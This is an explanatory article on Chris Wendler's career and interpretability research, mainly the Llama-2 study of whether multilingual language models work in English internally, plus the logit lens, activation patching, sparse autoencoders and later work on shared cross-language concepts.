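# Chris Wendler's interpretability work on latent languages and image-generation models

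## Chris Wendler's career, research aims and methods

Chris Wendler is a machine learning researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how neural networks compute their outputs. His two best-known studies both date from 2024. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veniamin Veselovsky, Giovanni Monea and Robert West looked inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, to find out whether models trained mostly on English text use English as an intermediate step when working in other languages. In the other study, Wendler and his joint first author Viacheslav Surkov split the internal computation of SDXL Turbo, an image generator, into pieces that a person can often name.

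### Career

Before turning to interpretability, Wendler worked in a more mathematical area of machine learning. He received his doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2023 with a thesis on data that, unlike sound and images, is not arranged on a line or a grid. Some of it is arranged on a powerset, the collection of all subsets of a set. In an auction, for example, a bidder assigns a value to each possible bundle of goods. Three goods make eight bundles, counting the empty one, and thirty make more than a billion, so a learning method has to estimate all the bidder's values from a tiny sample of them. The thesis also covers partially ordered sets, in which some pairs of elements have an order and others do not, and lattices, which are partially ordered sets with extra structure.

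Early in this research, Wendler, Alistarh and Püschel (2019) built a neural network for set functions, described in *Powerset Convolutional Neural Networks*. A convolutional network for images applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the output. Because subsets have no left or right, the researchers defined a separate basic shift for each element of the underlying set and derived their convolutions from those shifts.

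After ETH, Wendler did a postdoc with Robert West at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. There he turned to language models, and besides the interpretability studies he contributed to methods that force a model's output to follow a formal grammar. He then did a second postdoc in David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University in Boston. Bau's group runs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets outside researchers inspect and alter the internal states of very large open models, which few academic groups could run on their own machines.

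In an April 2026 copy of his homepage, Wendler describes himself as a research scientist at World Labs, where he trains world models. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to a player's or a robot's actions. The page links to a small example, a game of Pong in which a transformer generates each frame. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it would join the chipmaker AMD. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), the $8.2 billion deal closed in November, and the World Labs team will continue its model research at AMD. The copy of Wendler's homepage predates the sale, so his current position is unconfirmed.

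### The research plan and the page for students

Wendler described his aims for interpretability most fully in *Deciphering Deep Learning*, a plan he wrote in January 2025 for his time in Bau's lab. He proposed to find out what algorithms neural networks learn and how training produces them. Nobody writes these algorithms down. They result from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's parameters a little after each batch of examples.

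Four of his five research questions are about training. He wants to know how a model trained only to predict the next word becomes able to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Earlier researchers had found a mechanism that contributes to this ability by completing repeated patterns (after "A B … A" it predicts "B"), but they had not fully explained how the ability forms. He also asks how a model comes to represent many languages in a common form, and why training it to follow instructions on one set of tasks helps on other tasks. The fourth question is what extra training adds to a language model to make it a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. This had only just become possible to study, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that same month and,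 as Wendler notes, no comparable model had been openly available before.

He studies small artificial cases alongside real models. One can study multilingualism, for instance, by training a small network on the same Othello games written in several notations, each treated as a language, and checking whether it develops a common representation of the board. For real models, he planned to use OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the network saved at intermediate points in training. A researcher can run the same test on each copy to find when an ability appears.

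The fifth question concerns AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold does this far better than any human-written program, and Wendler hoped to extract scientific insight from it that biologists do not yet have. Lisa Schut and colleagues had done something similar with the game-playing system AlphaZero, extracting chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters. Wendler planned to start by checking whether AlphaFold's internal states encode known protein properties, using an existing dataset of more than 700 of them. He would then look for concepts that form late in training, which might be new to biologists, and work with biologists to refine pictures of them. The difficulty is that people find an amino-acid sequence or a folded protein much harder to read than a chess position. Wendler conceded that he is not a trained biologist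 and might fail to find collaborators, and he named image and video generators as the fallback. He later took part in research on a different protein model, ESMFold.

In *Prospective students and collaborators*, Wendler (2025) adds world models to his list of interests. He asks whether they form lasting representations of objects without being trained to, and whether they acquire something like intuitive physics. He also wants methods that go beyond a single token, the word or word-piece that a language model produces at each step. Most interpretability research examines one prediction at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Wendler describes meeting this limit while studying, with colleagues at EPFL and ETH, how models handle stories in which the characters hold different beliefs. They lacked a way to track the true state of affairs and each character's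 beliefs through a long written chain of reasoning.

Wendler mentions safety only briefly in the plan. He writes that a better understanding of networks would give people data-efficient ways to adapt them, for example "to make them multicultural and safe", but none of his four proposed projects is about safety. He also co-wrote *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the topics that language models refuse to discuss. The paper's jointly written introduction calls knowledge of these topics "crucial for AI safety and ethical deployment". He does not set out a developed position of his own on AI risk or governance in the plan, the page for students or his homepage.

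### How a transformer computes

The networks in most of these studies are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A language model first cuts its text into pieces called tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest Llama-2 model). A latent is the vector that the network holds for one token at one layer.

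A layer does not replace the latent. It computes an update and adds it:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + update

Attention contributes part of the update by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network contributes the rest by processing each token's latent separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. At the last token of a prompt, this sum starts as a representation of that token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Wendler and colleagues describe this change as gradual across the layers, which is why the middle layers are worth examining.

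After the last layer the model multiplies the latent by the unembedding, a matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. (It rescales the latent first, a detail that makes no difference to the idea.) The result is a list of scores z = Uh. A token's score is high when the latent points in the direction of that token's row. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

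If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent.

### The logit lens

The model applies the unembedding only once, after the last layer. But every layer adds to the same vector, so a latent from a middle layer has the same number of entries as a final one, and a researcher can apply the unembedding to it too. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this technique in 2020 and named it the logit lens (a logit is a score before the softmax).

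For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a researcher might find that the lens gives meaningless word-pieces for the first half of the layers and then, from layer 20 on, "Paris" with high probability. The latent at layer 20 must then already point towards the row for "Paris".

The lens does not show whether later layers use the answer it decodes. They might build on it, or they might fetch the same answer again from the latents of "Eiffel" and "Tower". The lens also misses any part of the latent that does not align with any token's row, and that part can be large. Wendler took these limits into account when interpreting the Llama-2 results. Although he could decode the English answer from the middle layers whatever the language of the prompt, he did not conclude that the model literally translates into English and back.

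### Activation patching

A researcher can test whether the later layers use a latent by changing it and observing the effect. Activation patching does this with two runs of the same model. In the first run, the prompt is "The Colosseum stands in the city of", and the researcher stores the last token's latent at layer 20. In the second run, the prompt is the one about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the researcher replaces the last token's latent with the stored one and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model then answers "Rome", the later layers used the stored latent.

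The swap supports a causal claim because all the other latents at layer 20 are exactly what they were in the ordinary Eiffel Tower run, so only the swap can explain the new answer. With the lens alone, something earlier might have caused both the "Paris" in the middle and the "Paris" at the end, without the first influencing the second.

After the final layer, the last token's latent completely determines the output, so a patch there always succeeds and is uninformative. The useful finding is the earliest layer at which a patch works. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because other tokens' latents may hold the same information and restore the old answer. A successful patch transfers everything in the latent, so it doesn't show which part changed the output.

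In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues patched latents between translation prompts that differed in both the word and the languages, to test whether a concept could be transferred without its language. Wendler has also studied interventions much smaller than patching a whole latent. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Julian Minder, Wendler and colleagues found a single direction that controls whether a model answers from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training.

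### Sparse autoencoders

Minder and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Often a researcher does not, and would like an inventory of what a latent contains. The individual numbers are little help, because networks seem to represent far more concepts than a latent has numbers, and do so by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It rests on a bet that any one latent involves only a few of them:

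h ≈ Σ s_i f_i

The vectors f_i are the features. They form a dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of entries in h, and they stay the same for every latent. The coefficients s_i differ from latent to latent, and nearly all of them are zero. An encoder computes the coefficients from h, typically as s = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts both to make the sum close to h while keeping it sparse, for example by minimising

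‖h − Σ s_i f_i‖² + λ Σ s_i

where λ sets the price of using features. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the k largest coefficients.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, and the latent is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can rebuild it exactly with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6, and the third can do so alone with coefficient 2. The error is zero in both cases, but the coefficients sum to 2.8 with two features and 2 with one, so training favors the single feature. If the network encodes, say, the plural in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder has isolated it. This resembles Wendler's doctoral research, much of which relied on functions that become a sum of few terms in the right basis. The basis there came from the mathematics, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to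 learn its dictionary from data.

Training does not label the features, so a researcher looks at the inputs for which a feature's coefficient is largest and guesses what they have in common. The guess can be wrong or too narrow, and, like a logit lens reading, it is based only on observation. Researchers again test it by intervening. They raise or zero one coefficient, put the altered latent back and run the rest of the network. In an image generator, each latent belongs to a location in the picture, so they can make the change in one region and look at what appears there.

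## Whether Llama-2 works in English: the 2024 study

Meta trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens, 89.7 percent of them English. Another 8.38 percent had no identified language and was partly program code, according to *MEXA* (2024), a study of how well English-centred models work in other languages. All other languages together made up about 2 percent, with German at 0.17 percent and Chinese at 0.13 percent. The Chinese share still came to 2.6 billion tokens, but English had almost 700 times as many. It was unclear how a model trained on this mix could do so well in languages other than English.

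One possible explanation is that the model uses English as a pivot language: it translates its input into English, works out the answer in English and translates the answer back. Other researchers had already obtained better results by translating prompts into English before giving them to a model, and many people assumed that models do the same thing internally. Wendler and colleagues quote, for example, a 2023 news article by Rait Piir, according to which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". As far as they knew, nobody had tested the idea. They thought it mattered because using English internally could carry English grammar, metaphors and even emotional attitudes into answers in other languages.

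The paper lists all four authors as equal contributors, so Wendler's name coming first doesn't mean he did more of the work. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Prompts with only one right answer

The logit lens yields tokens, but a token doesn't always belong to one language. "An", for instance, is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore wrote prompts whose next token is both obvious and attributable to a single language. They used three tasks:

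- **Translation.** The prompt lists four words with their translations, say from French to Chinese. It then gives a fifth French word and breaks off where the Chinese one should come.
- **Repetition.** The layout is the same, but the word on the right is identical to the one on the left, so the model only has to copy.
- **Cloze.** The model fills a gap in a sentence, such as one about something people often give as a gift and find in gardens. Two solved examples come first.

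To choose the words, Wendler and his coauthors searched Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. They found 139, mostly nouns. They then translated these into German, French and Russian and removed any word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart. For example, they removed the French "photographier" because it shares the token "photo" with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

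Many of the remaining European words take several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. This method can overstate a word's probability, since "f" begins many other words, and it can inflate English more than Chinese, since "flower" has eight such tokens and its Chinese equivalent "花" has two. But the method can't account for the main result, because the complete word "flower" also appears as the lens's top prediction.

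The researchers ran the tasks on all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. For each prompt, they applied the logit lens to the last token's latent at every layer.

### Why the researchers rejected the tuned lens

A more accurate lens already existed. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, had found the logit lens unreliable on several models. On BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two other openly available language models, its top choice in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had been given as input. On another model, GPT-Neo, it consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final layer does. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

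tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. This is usually an advantage, but here it would have removed the evidence of English in the middle layers. If a middle latent favors "flower" and the model's final output is "花", training pushes the lens to decode that latent as "花". A researcher using the lens might then see Chinese in the middle layers as well.

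Wendler and colleagues kept the untrained logit lens and accepted its known bias. A general bias towards English tokens would not produce "flower" for one prompt and "mountain" for the next, so the lens must be detecting something about the meaning of the answer. But the bias could determine whether the English or the Chinese word for that meaning ranks first. The researchers interpret their results in a similar way.

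### From "fleur" to "花" by way of "flower"

In one of the translation prompts, the fifth French word is "fleur", and Llama-2-7B correctly answers "花". When the researchers decoded the earlier layers, the first ones gave no sensible answer. In the middle layers the top token was "flower", although the prompt contains no English, and "花" replaced it only near the final layer.

Averaged over all prompts, the word probabilities follow the same pattern at every model size, both for translation into Chinese and for the Chinese cloze task. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines, while the Chinese word's grows slowly, overtakes it and jumps in the last few layers. With German, French or Russian as the target language, the English word's probability again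 rises first.

The researchers also mapped latents and tokens in two dimensions for translation from German to Chinese, placing each latent near the tokens it makes probable. The English and Chinese tokens formed two clusters. From layer to layer, the latents passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the authors distinguish three phases of translation into Chinese:

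| Layers | Entropy | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to about 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. An even spread over 2ⁿ tokens has an entropy of n bits, so the maximum for 32,000 tokens is just under 15. At 14 bits the probability is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, while 1 to 2 bits is about as uncertain as an even spread over two to four tokens.

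### Token energy

The first three columns could easily suggest that Llama-2 translates into English and then out of it. But the lens registers only the part of a latent that aligns with the vectors of the tokens, and the authors wanted to know how large that part is. They defined a latent's squared token energy as

E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] / [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖² ]

Here v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Û is the unembedding with every row rescaled to length one. Double bars around a vector or matrix mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

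The formula's numerator is the average squared cosine between the latent and all the tokens. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The denominator is the same average among the tokens themselves. A latent with an energy of 1 aligns with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. A latent with an energy of 0 is at right angles to every token, so the lens gives every token a score of zero and can't decode the latent.

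An energy of 20 percent means that E² is 0.04, so the average squared cosine is a twenty-fifth of a typical token's. At 30 percent, E² is 0.09, more than twice as much but still small. These percentages are relative to a typical token, not fractions of the latent that are about tokens. The latent can't be split cleanly into a part about tokens and a part about something else, because the token vectors in Llama-2-70B extend in all 8,192 dimensions, though unevenly, with a quarter of the main directions accounting for half of the variation.

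Token energy stays mostly flat until about layer 70 and jumps just as Chinese becomes more probable than English. While English is more probable, the energy is about as low as in the early layers, where the lens shows no answer. If the model first produced the English word and then started again from there, one would expect the latent to resemble an output of "flower" at some point in the middle layers, with correspondingly high token energy.

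### Concepts that lie closer to English

Wendler and his coauthors proposed another explanation. They suggest that in the first phase, the model reassembles words that the tokenizer has split and combines them into larger units of meaning. In the second, the latent represents a concept in what they call the model's concept space, along with the context and the target language. Most of this information has no effect on the immediate token scores, which keeps the token energy low. English words lie closer to the concepts than Chinese words do, which they attribute to the training data. In the last phase, the model selects a word in the target language and discards information that is no longer needed.

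An invented example, based on the authors' own three-dimensional sketch, shows how English can lead without any translation into English. Let the first axis stand for language (English negative, Chinese positive), the second for the concept, and the third for everything else, such as context. The vectors are:

- English token: (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Chinese token: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- middle latent: (0, 0.5, 0.87)

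To get a token's score, multiply matching entries and add up the results:

English: (−0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = 0.4

Chinese: (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = 0.3

The English token scores higher even though the latent has no language component. The only reason is that the English token has a larger concept component, 0.8 against 0.6. The latent's largest entry, 0.87, doesn't affect either score.

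The token energy of this latent is 0.5. The average squared cosine is 0.125 between the latent and the tokens and 0.5 among the tokens, so E² = 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. If the model had translated into English, the latent would have moved to (−0.6, 0.8, 0), where the English score is 1, the Chinese score is 0 and the energy is 1. According to the 2024 study, the latent instead goes straight from the middle position to the Chinese token, and the energy reaches 1 only then.

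In the real model, the lens can turn a small lean towards English into near certainty, rather than a lead of only 0.4 to 0.3, because the vectors are much longer. Latents in Llama-2-70B have a length of about 90 and tokens have an average length of 1.52, so a score is roughly 137 times the cosine. If the cosines of two tokens of average length differ by 0.05, one token is more than 900 times as probable as the other.

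This account fits the measurements, but low token energy doesn't prove it. A latent might contain the English word in its small token-aligned part and use the rest for context, and the later layers might rely on that English part. Observation alone can't exclude this, which is why Wendler and others later turned to interventions. In the 2024 paper, Wendler and his coauthors wrote that English could still be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

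### Copying, Estonian and other limits

The English phase is weaker when the model only has to copy. In the repetition task, German, French and Russian words still appear after their English versions, but earlier than in the other tasks. The probability of Chinese words rises together with that of the English ones, or faster. It is a little surprising that copying involves English at all. "Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that the model has to understand the prompt to recognise that it should copy, and that this understanding is available only in concept space.

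They think tokenization might explain why Chinese differs. All the Chinese words in the repetition task are single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian ones. If a language has its own token for a word, perhaps the model needs the detour through English less. This would be another disadvantage for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

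The study's own test on Estonian fits this explanation poorly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, so the detour through English should be especially clear. But when Llama-2-7B copies Estonian words, they become more probable than the English ones in the middle layers, much as Chinese words do. In translation, English leads in the middle layers as usual, and the model's final success rate is lower than in the main languages. The cloze task was too hard, with a final success probability of 0 percent. Wendler and his co-authors suspect that Llama-2 had seen too little Estonian, and say that accepting synonyms or having people write the sentences might have helped.

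Wendler and colleagues also repeated the Chinese tests on Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family, and got consistent results. They took this as a sign that their findings are universal, but two model families are limited evidence for that. They did not test a model trained on a different mix of languages, so their explanation that the training data causes the lean toward English remained a plausible guess. They recommended studying versions of Llama-2 with further training in other languages.

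"Do Llamas Work in English?" acknowledges several remaining limits. The tasks are "toy-like", and each covers the start of a single word, whereas people mostly use language models to write whole passages. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so it can't be used on closed commercial systems. Wendler and his colleagues also knew little about how concept space is organised in its thousands of dimensions.

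### How the authors explained the result

EPFL's article for the public, *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, opens with the statement that language models trained mainly on English "seem to use English internally". Robert West gives a more careful explanation later in the article. He describes the logit lens as forcing the model to answer after each layer, and says that Chinese becomes more likely than English only in the last four to five layers. The paper's third phase is longer, at ten layers. The article's writer mentions the simple hypothesis that the model translates into English and back. West explains the researchers' preferred theory, in which the model works with concepts and represents them similarly to English words.

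West also worries about a monoculture, because some engineers deliberately translate material into English for the model and translate its answer back. He warns that "what you cannot express in English will not be expressed". The study did not measure whether Llama-2's internal lean toward English changes what the model writes. Wendler and his coauthors left that question for later research and suggested borrowing from psycholinguistics, where researchers have found that a concept can carry different emotional values in different languages. West proposed interviewing models in several languages and giving them behavioral tests, as psychologists do with people.

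In his January 2025 research plan, Wendler wrote that he had not found English to be a pivot "in the literal sense". He had found English answers in the middle layers on simple word-level tasks, which he thought was probably because the models learn concepts independent of language. He did not mention that these concepts lean towards English, which the 2024 paper had treated as a central finding.

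## Testing for concepts independent of language, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 study of Llama-2 left open whether the later layers use the English words seen with the logit lens in the middle layers. To find out, Wendler and several of the same colleagues used activation patching. The first results appeared in a workshop paper, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The full paper, *Separating Tongue from Thought*, followed at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with Clément Dumas and Wendler as joint first authors.

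### Language first, then the word

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B pairs of translation prompts that shared neither the word nor the languages. In one pair, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the first prompt and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. Each prompt began with five solved examples. The researchers copied the last token's latent from the German–Italian run, inserted it at the same layer of the French–Chinese run and recorded the answer. They did this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts and accepted any synonym listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

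| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | What the copied latent supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | the output language |
| from about 16 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | the output language and the concept |

At the layers in the middle row, the model already takes the output language, Italian, from the copied latent, but it still takes the concept "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. Llama-2-7B therefore determines the output language a few layers before it determines the word.

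Patching at the early layers had no effect, which could mean several things, so the researchers ran a separate check. They built source prompts with the usual layout but random words in random languages, which left no task to work out. Patching from these prompts up to layer 11 did no harm either. The researchers think the latent at this stage only marks where a translation should go.

In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, the "limone" stage is less pronounced, which suggests that the two steps overlap more. The title of *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) puts the steps in the same order. The researchers patched last tokens at 18 of the 34 layers of a Gemma model and added a control in which the copied latent comes from an unrelated example. If such a latent still changes the output language, the change can't depend on the meaning of the original word.

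### Averaging a concept over several languages

A model could determine the output language first and still have no concepts independent of language. Dumas and colleagues compared two hypotheses. If concept and language are separable, the model identifies the concept BOOK and then needs one mechanism per output language to find the word. If they are entangled, the model represents only language-specific versions of the concept, such as a German book or a Russian book, and needs a mechanism for each ordered pair of languages. For ten languages, the first hypothesis requires 10 mechanisms and the second requires 90.

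They first tried to produce the one combination missing from the table, "book" in Chinese. This time they patched the last token of the word to be translated, which left the end of the prompt and its instruction to answer in Chinese unchanged. They replaced the latent at a chosen layer and all later ones, because the end of the prompt seems to collect the concept over several layers. Llama-2-7B then output "书" ("book") as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. With later patches, the concept of lemon had already been transferred to the end of the prompt.

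This result fits both hypotheses, since an entangled German book could still pass through a German-to-Chinese mechanism. The deciding test was to patch in an average over several languages. Suppose that the latent for a concept in language i is a sum of a concept part c and a language part lᵢ:

zᵢ = c + lᵢ

The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ zᵢ = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

If concept and language are represented separately, averaging the vectors for the same concept in different languages leaves the concept part unchanged and blends only the language parts. In an invented example, suppose the first two entries of a vector represent the concept and the third represents the language. If the vector for "book" is (3, 1, 2) in German and (3, 1, −2) in Russian, the average is (3, 1, 0), which still represents a book. If concept and language are entangled, the Russian vector could instead be (−1,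 3, −2). The average would then be (1, 2, 0), which needn't represent a book in any language.

The researchers averaged over five source prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single source prompt. The improvement also appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

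The algebra implies only that averaging does no damage, so it doesn't explain the gain. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate when one gives a poor representation of the concept. In support of this, averaging over five prompts with the same language pair but different solved examples brought no gain.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues later repeated the averaging test on another model, EuroLLM, in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), and had people read the answers. Some of the gain did not come from better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging changed the answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney", because other languages don't share the ambiguity. Averaging also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English when the expected answer was "tower". The improvement is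 therefore weaker evidence of translation ability, but this does not weaken the case for shared concepts, because the average can only select the common meaning if the languages represent it in a common way.

### Writing definitions, and what the averages can't show

The workshop paper had tested only for single words. For the full paper, the researchers patched averaged latents into a prompt for a dictionary definition and let the model write one. They used a separate language model to measure how similar the definitions were to those in BabelNet. The definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, and sometimes better. Latents from translation prompts and definition prompts gave similar results, so the model seems to build much the same representation for both tasks.

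Dumas and colleagues, however, took their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words, such as "book" and "lemon", for which most languages have a close equivalent. They did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, and they acknowledge that concept and language might be entangled in subtler ways. Averaging is also poorly suited to detecting such entanglement. If the Russian word for "home" has associations that its equivalents in the other languages lack, averaging dilutes them, and the model can still output the right Chinese noun.

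The test also doesn't rule out English as the common element. In the equation above, c could be a language-neutral concept, or it could be the model's representation of the English word "book", if the model converts every input to English. Averaging would preserve either one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a separate representation for each language, but much weaker evidence about how closely the shared representation is tied to English.

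### Shared grammar

Words for objects are a favorable case because objects such as books are much the same in most places. Grammar varies more. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and nouns with the same meaning can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and in Aya-23-8B.

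They trained a sparse autoencoder on the latents from layer 16 of each model. For each language and grammatical property, they also trained a simple classifier to detect that property from the latents, for instance whether a text contains a plural. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature mattered to the classifier:

effect ≈ slope of the classifier's score × change in the feature's coefficient

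This linear estimate takes much less compute than running the model again for each feature. For every language and property, the researchers kept the 32 most influential features and compared the lists. The overlap between languages reached 50 percent for some properties. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

In Llama-3-8B, the classifiers' average accuracy fell sharply, to 61 percent, when the researchers removed all the features that mattered in two or more languages. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent, so a small set of very general features accounted for most of the drop.

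A classifier can show that a latent contains information, but not that the model uses it to generate text. So the researchers also changed a single feature while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected other properties. But for some properties one feature wasn't enough, and the researchers often had to raise a coefficient far beyond its natural range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

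Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the common language inside these models may consist of concepts rather than English words, though they expect the concepts to lean towards English. The similar results for the two models suggest that shared grammar doesn't require a balanced training mix. They trained the autoencoders on mostly English text, so the autoencoders may still have learned few features for distinctions that English doesn't make, even though the team checked that they could also rebuild latents from other languages.

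### The order of steps in recalling facts

A translation prompt already contains the answer in another language. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) instead applied patching to prompts that require the model to recall a fact. They used XGLM and EuroLLM, which had far more multilingual training than Llama-2, and mT5, which has a separate network for processing the input.

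In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, copying the last token's latent from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt asking for the official language of France often produces "París", with the Spanish accent. The latent contains the question at this stage, but not yet the output language. If the Spanish prompt asks for the capital of Germany, copying the latent at a somewhat later layer can produce "Berlin" in its English spelling. That latent contains both the question and the language, while the country still comes from the Spanish prompt. In mT5, the latent starts to contain the question and the language at about the same point.

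Both groups describe this as the reverse of the order in translation, where the language came first, but the two results fit a single sequence of task, language and answer. In the translation experiment, both prompts ask for a translation, so a patch can't reveal when the model works out the task. The language there comes before the word to be produced, and Fierro and colleagues found that it also comes before the answer in factual recall. Nobody has tested all three steps in one experiment.

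The study supports the concept-space account in another way, because an instruction formed in English works on a country named in Spanish. But the researchers always patched from English, so they did not show that an instruction formed in Turkish works equally well on a Korean sentence.

### From single words to running text

In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues, including Wendler, studied longer outputs than the single short answers discussed so far. Contrastive decoding improves a model's answers by subtracting a weaker model's token scores from its own, which makes the weaker model's typical mistakes less likely. A variant called DoLa needs no second model because it uses scores decoded from an early layer of the first. But the early layers don't give higher scores to tokens in the right language. When Mistral-7B solved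 math problems in Chinese, Chinese tokens dominated only in the last few layers, so DoLa subtracted scores for mostly English tokens from scores for Chinese ones.

The researchers instead made the weak version by skipping about an eighth of the layers, in the lower half of the network. Its output is in the right language, but the reasoning is poorer. On school-level math problems in 11 languages, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 24.5 to 29.2 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for DoLa. Llama 3 8B's average rose from 38.5 to 42.7 percent.

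This is only suggestive evidence about internal languages. The new method also raised Mistral's score in English, from 45.6 to as much as 54 percent, and DoLa made another model, Deepseek 7B, much worse in English too. A language mismatch can't explain either result.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, made the strongest case that they do. They had four large models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French nouns, but no English equivalent appeared before the function words "du" and "le". In Mandarin, the share of words preceded by their English equivalents ranged from 71 percent for Gemma-2-27B to 41 percent for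 Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

The lens has the same weakness here as in 2024, so Schut and colleagues added an intervention called steering. They computed the difference between latents for sentences about a topic and latents for other sentences, then added this steering vector to the model's latents to make the model write about that topic. Steering vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. They argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if the space is truly neutral.

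Another possible reason is that a model that has read far more English may represent the topic more cleanly in English, with less noise around the same shared concept. The vectors from different languages were quite similar. In a further test, the researchers blended latents for the same fact in two languages, and the model mostly kept the answer while changing only the language it answered in, as one would expect if concept and language are separable. Schut and colleagues present their finding as a challenge to a language-neutral concept space, but the Llama-2 study had already placed that space closer to English, so their results contradict only the idea that the space is neutral between languages.

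### How English the shared space is

In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model answered the French and Chinese prompts with synonyms in those languages. However, the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words, while other languages relied more on features of their own. English seems to be this model's default output language, but not the language of its whole computation.

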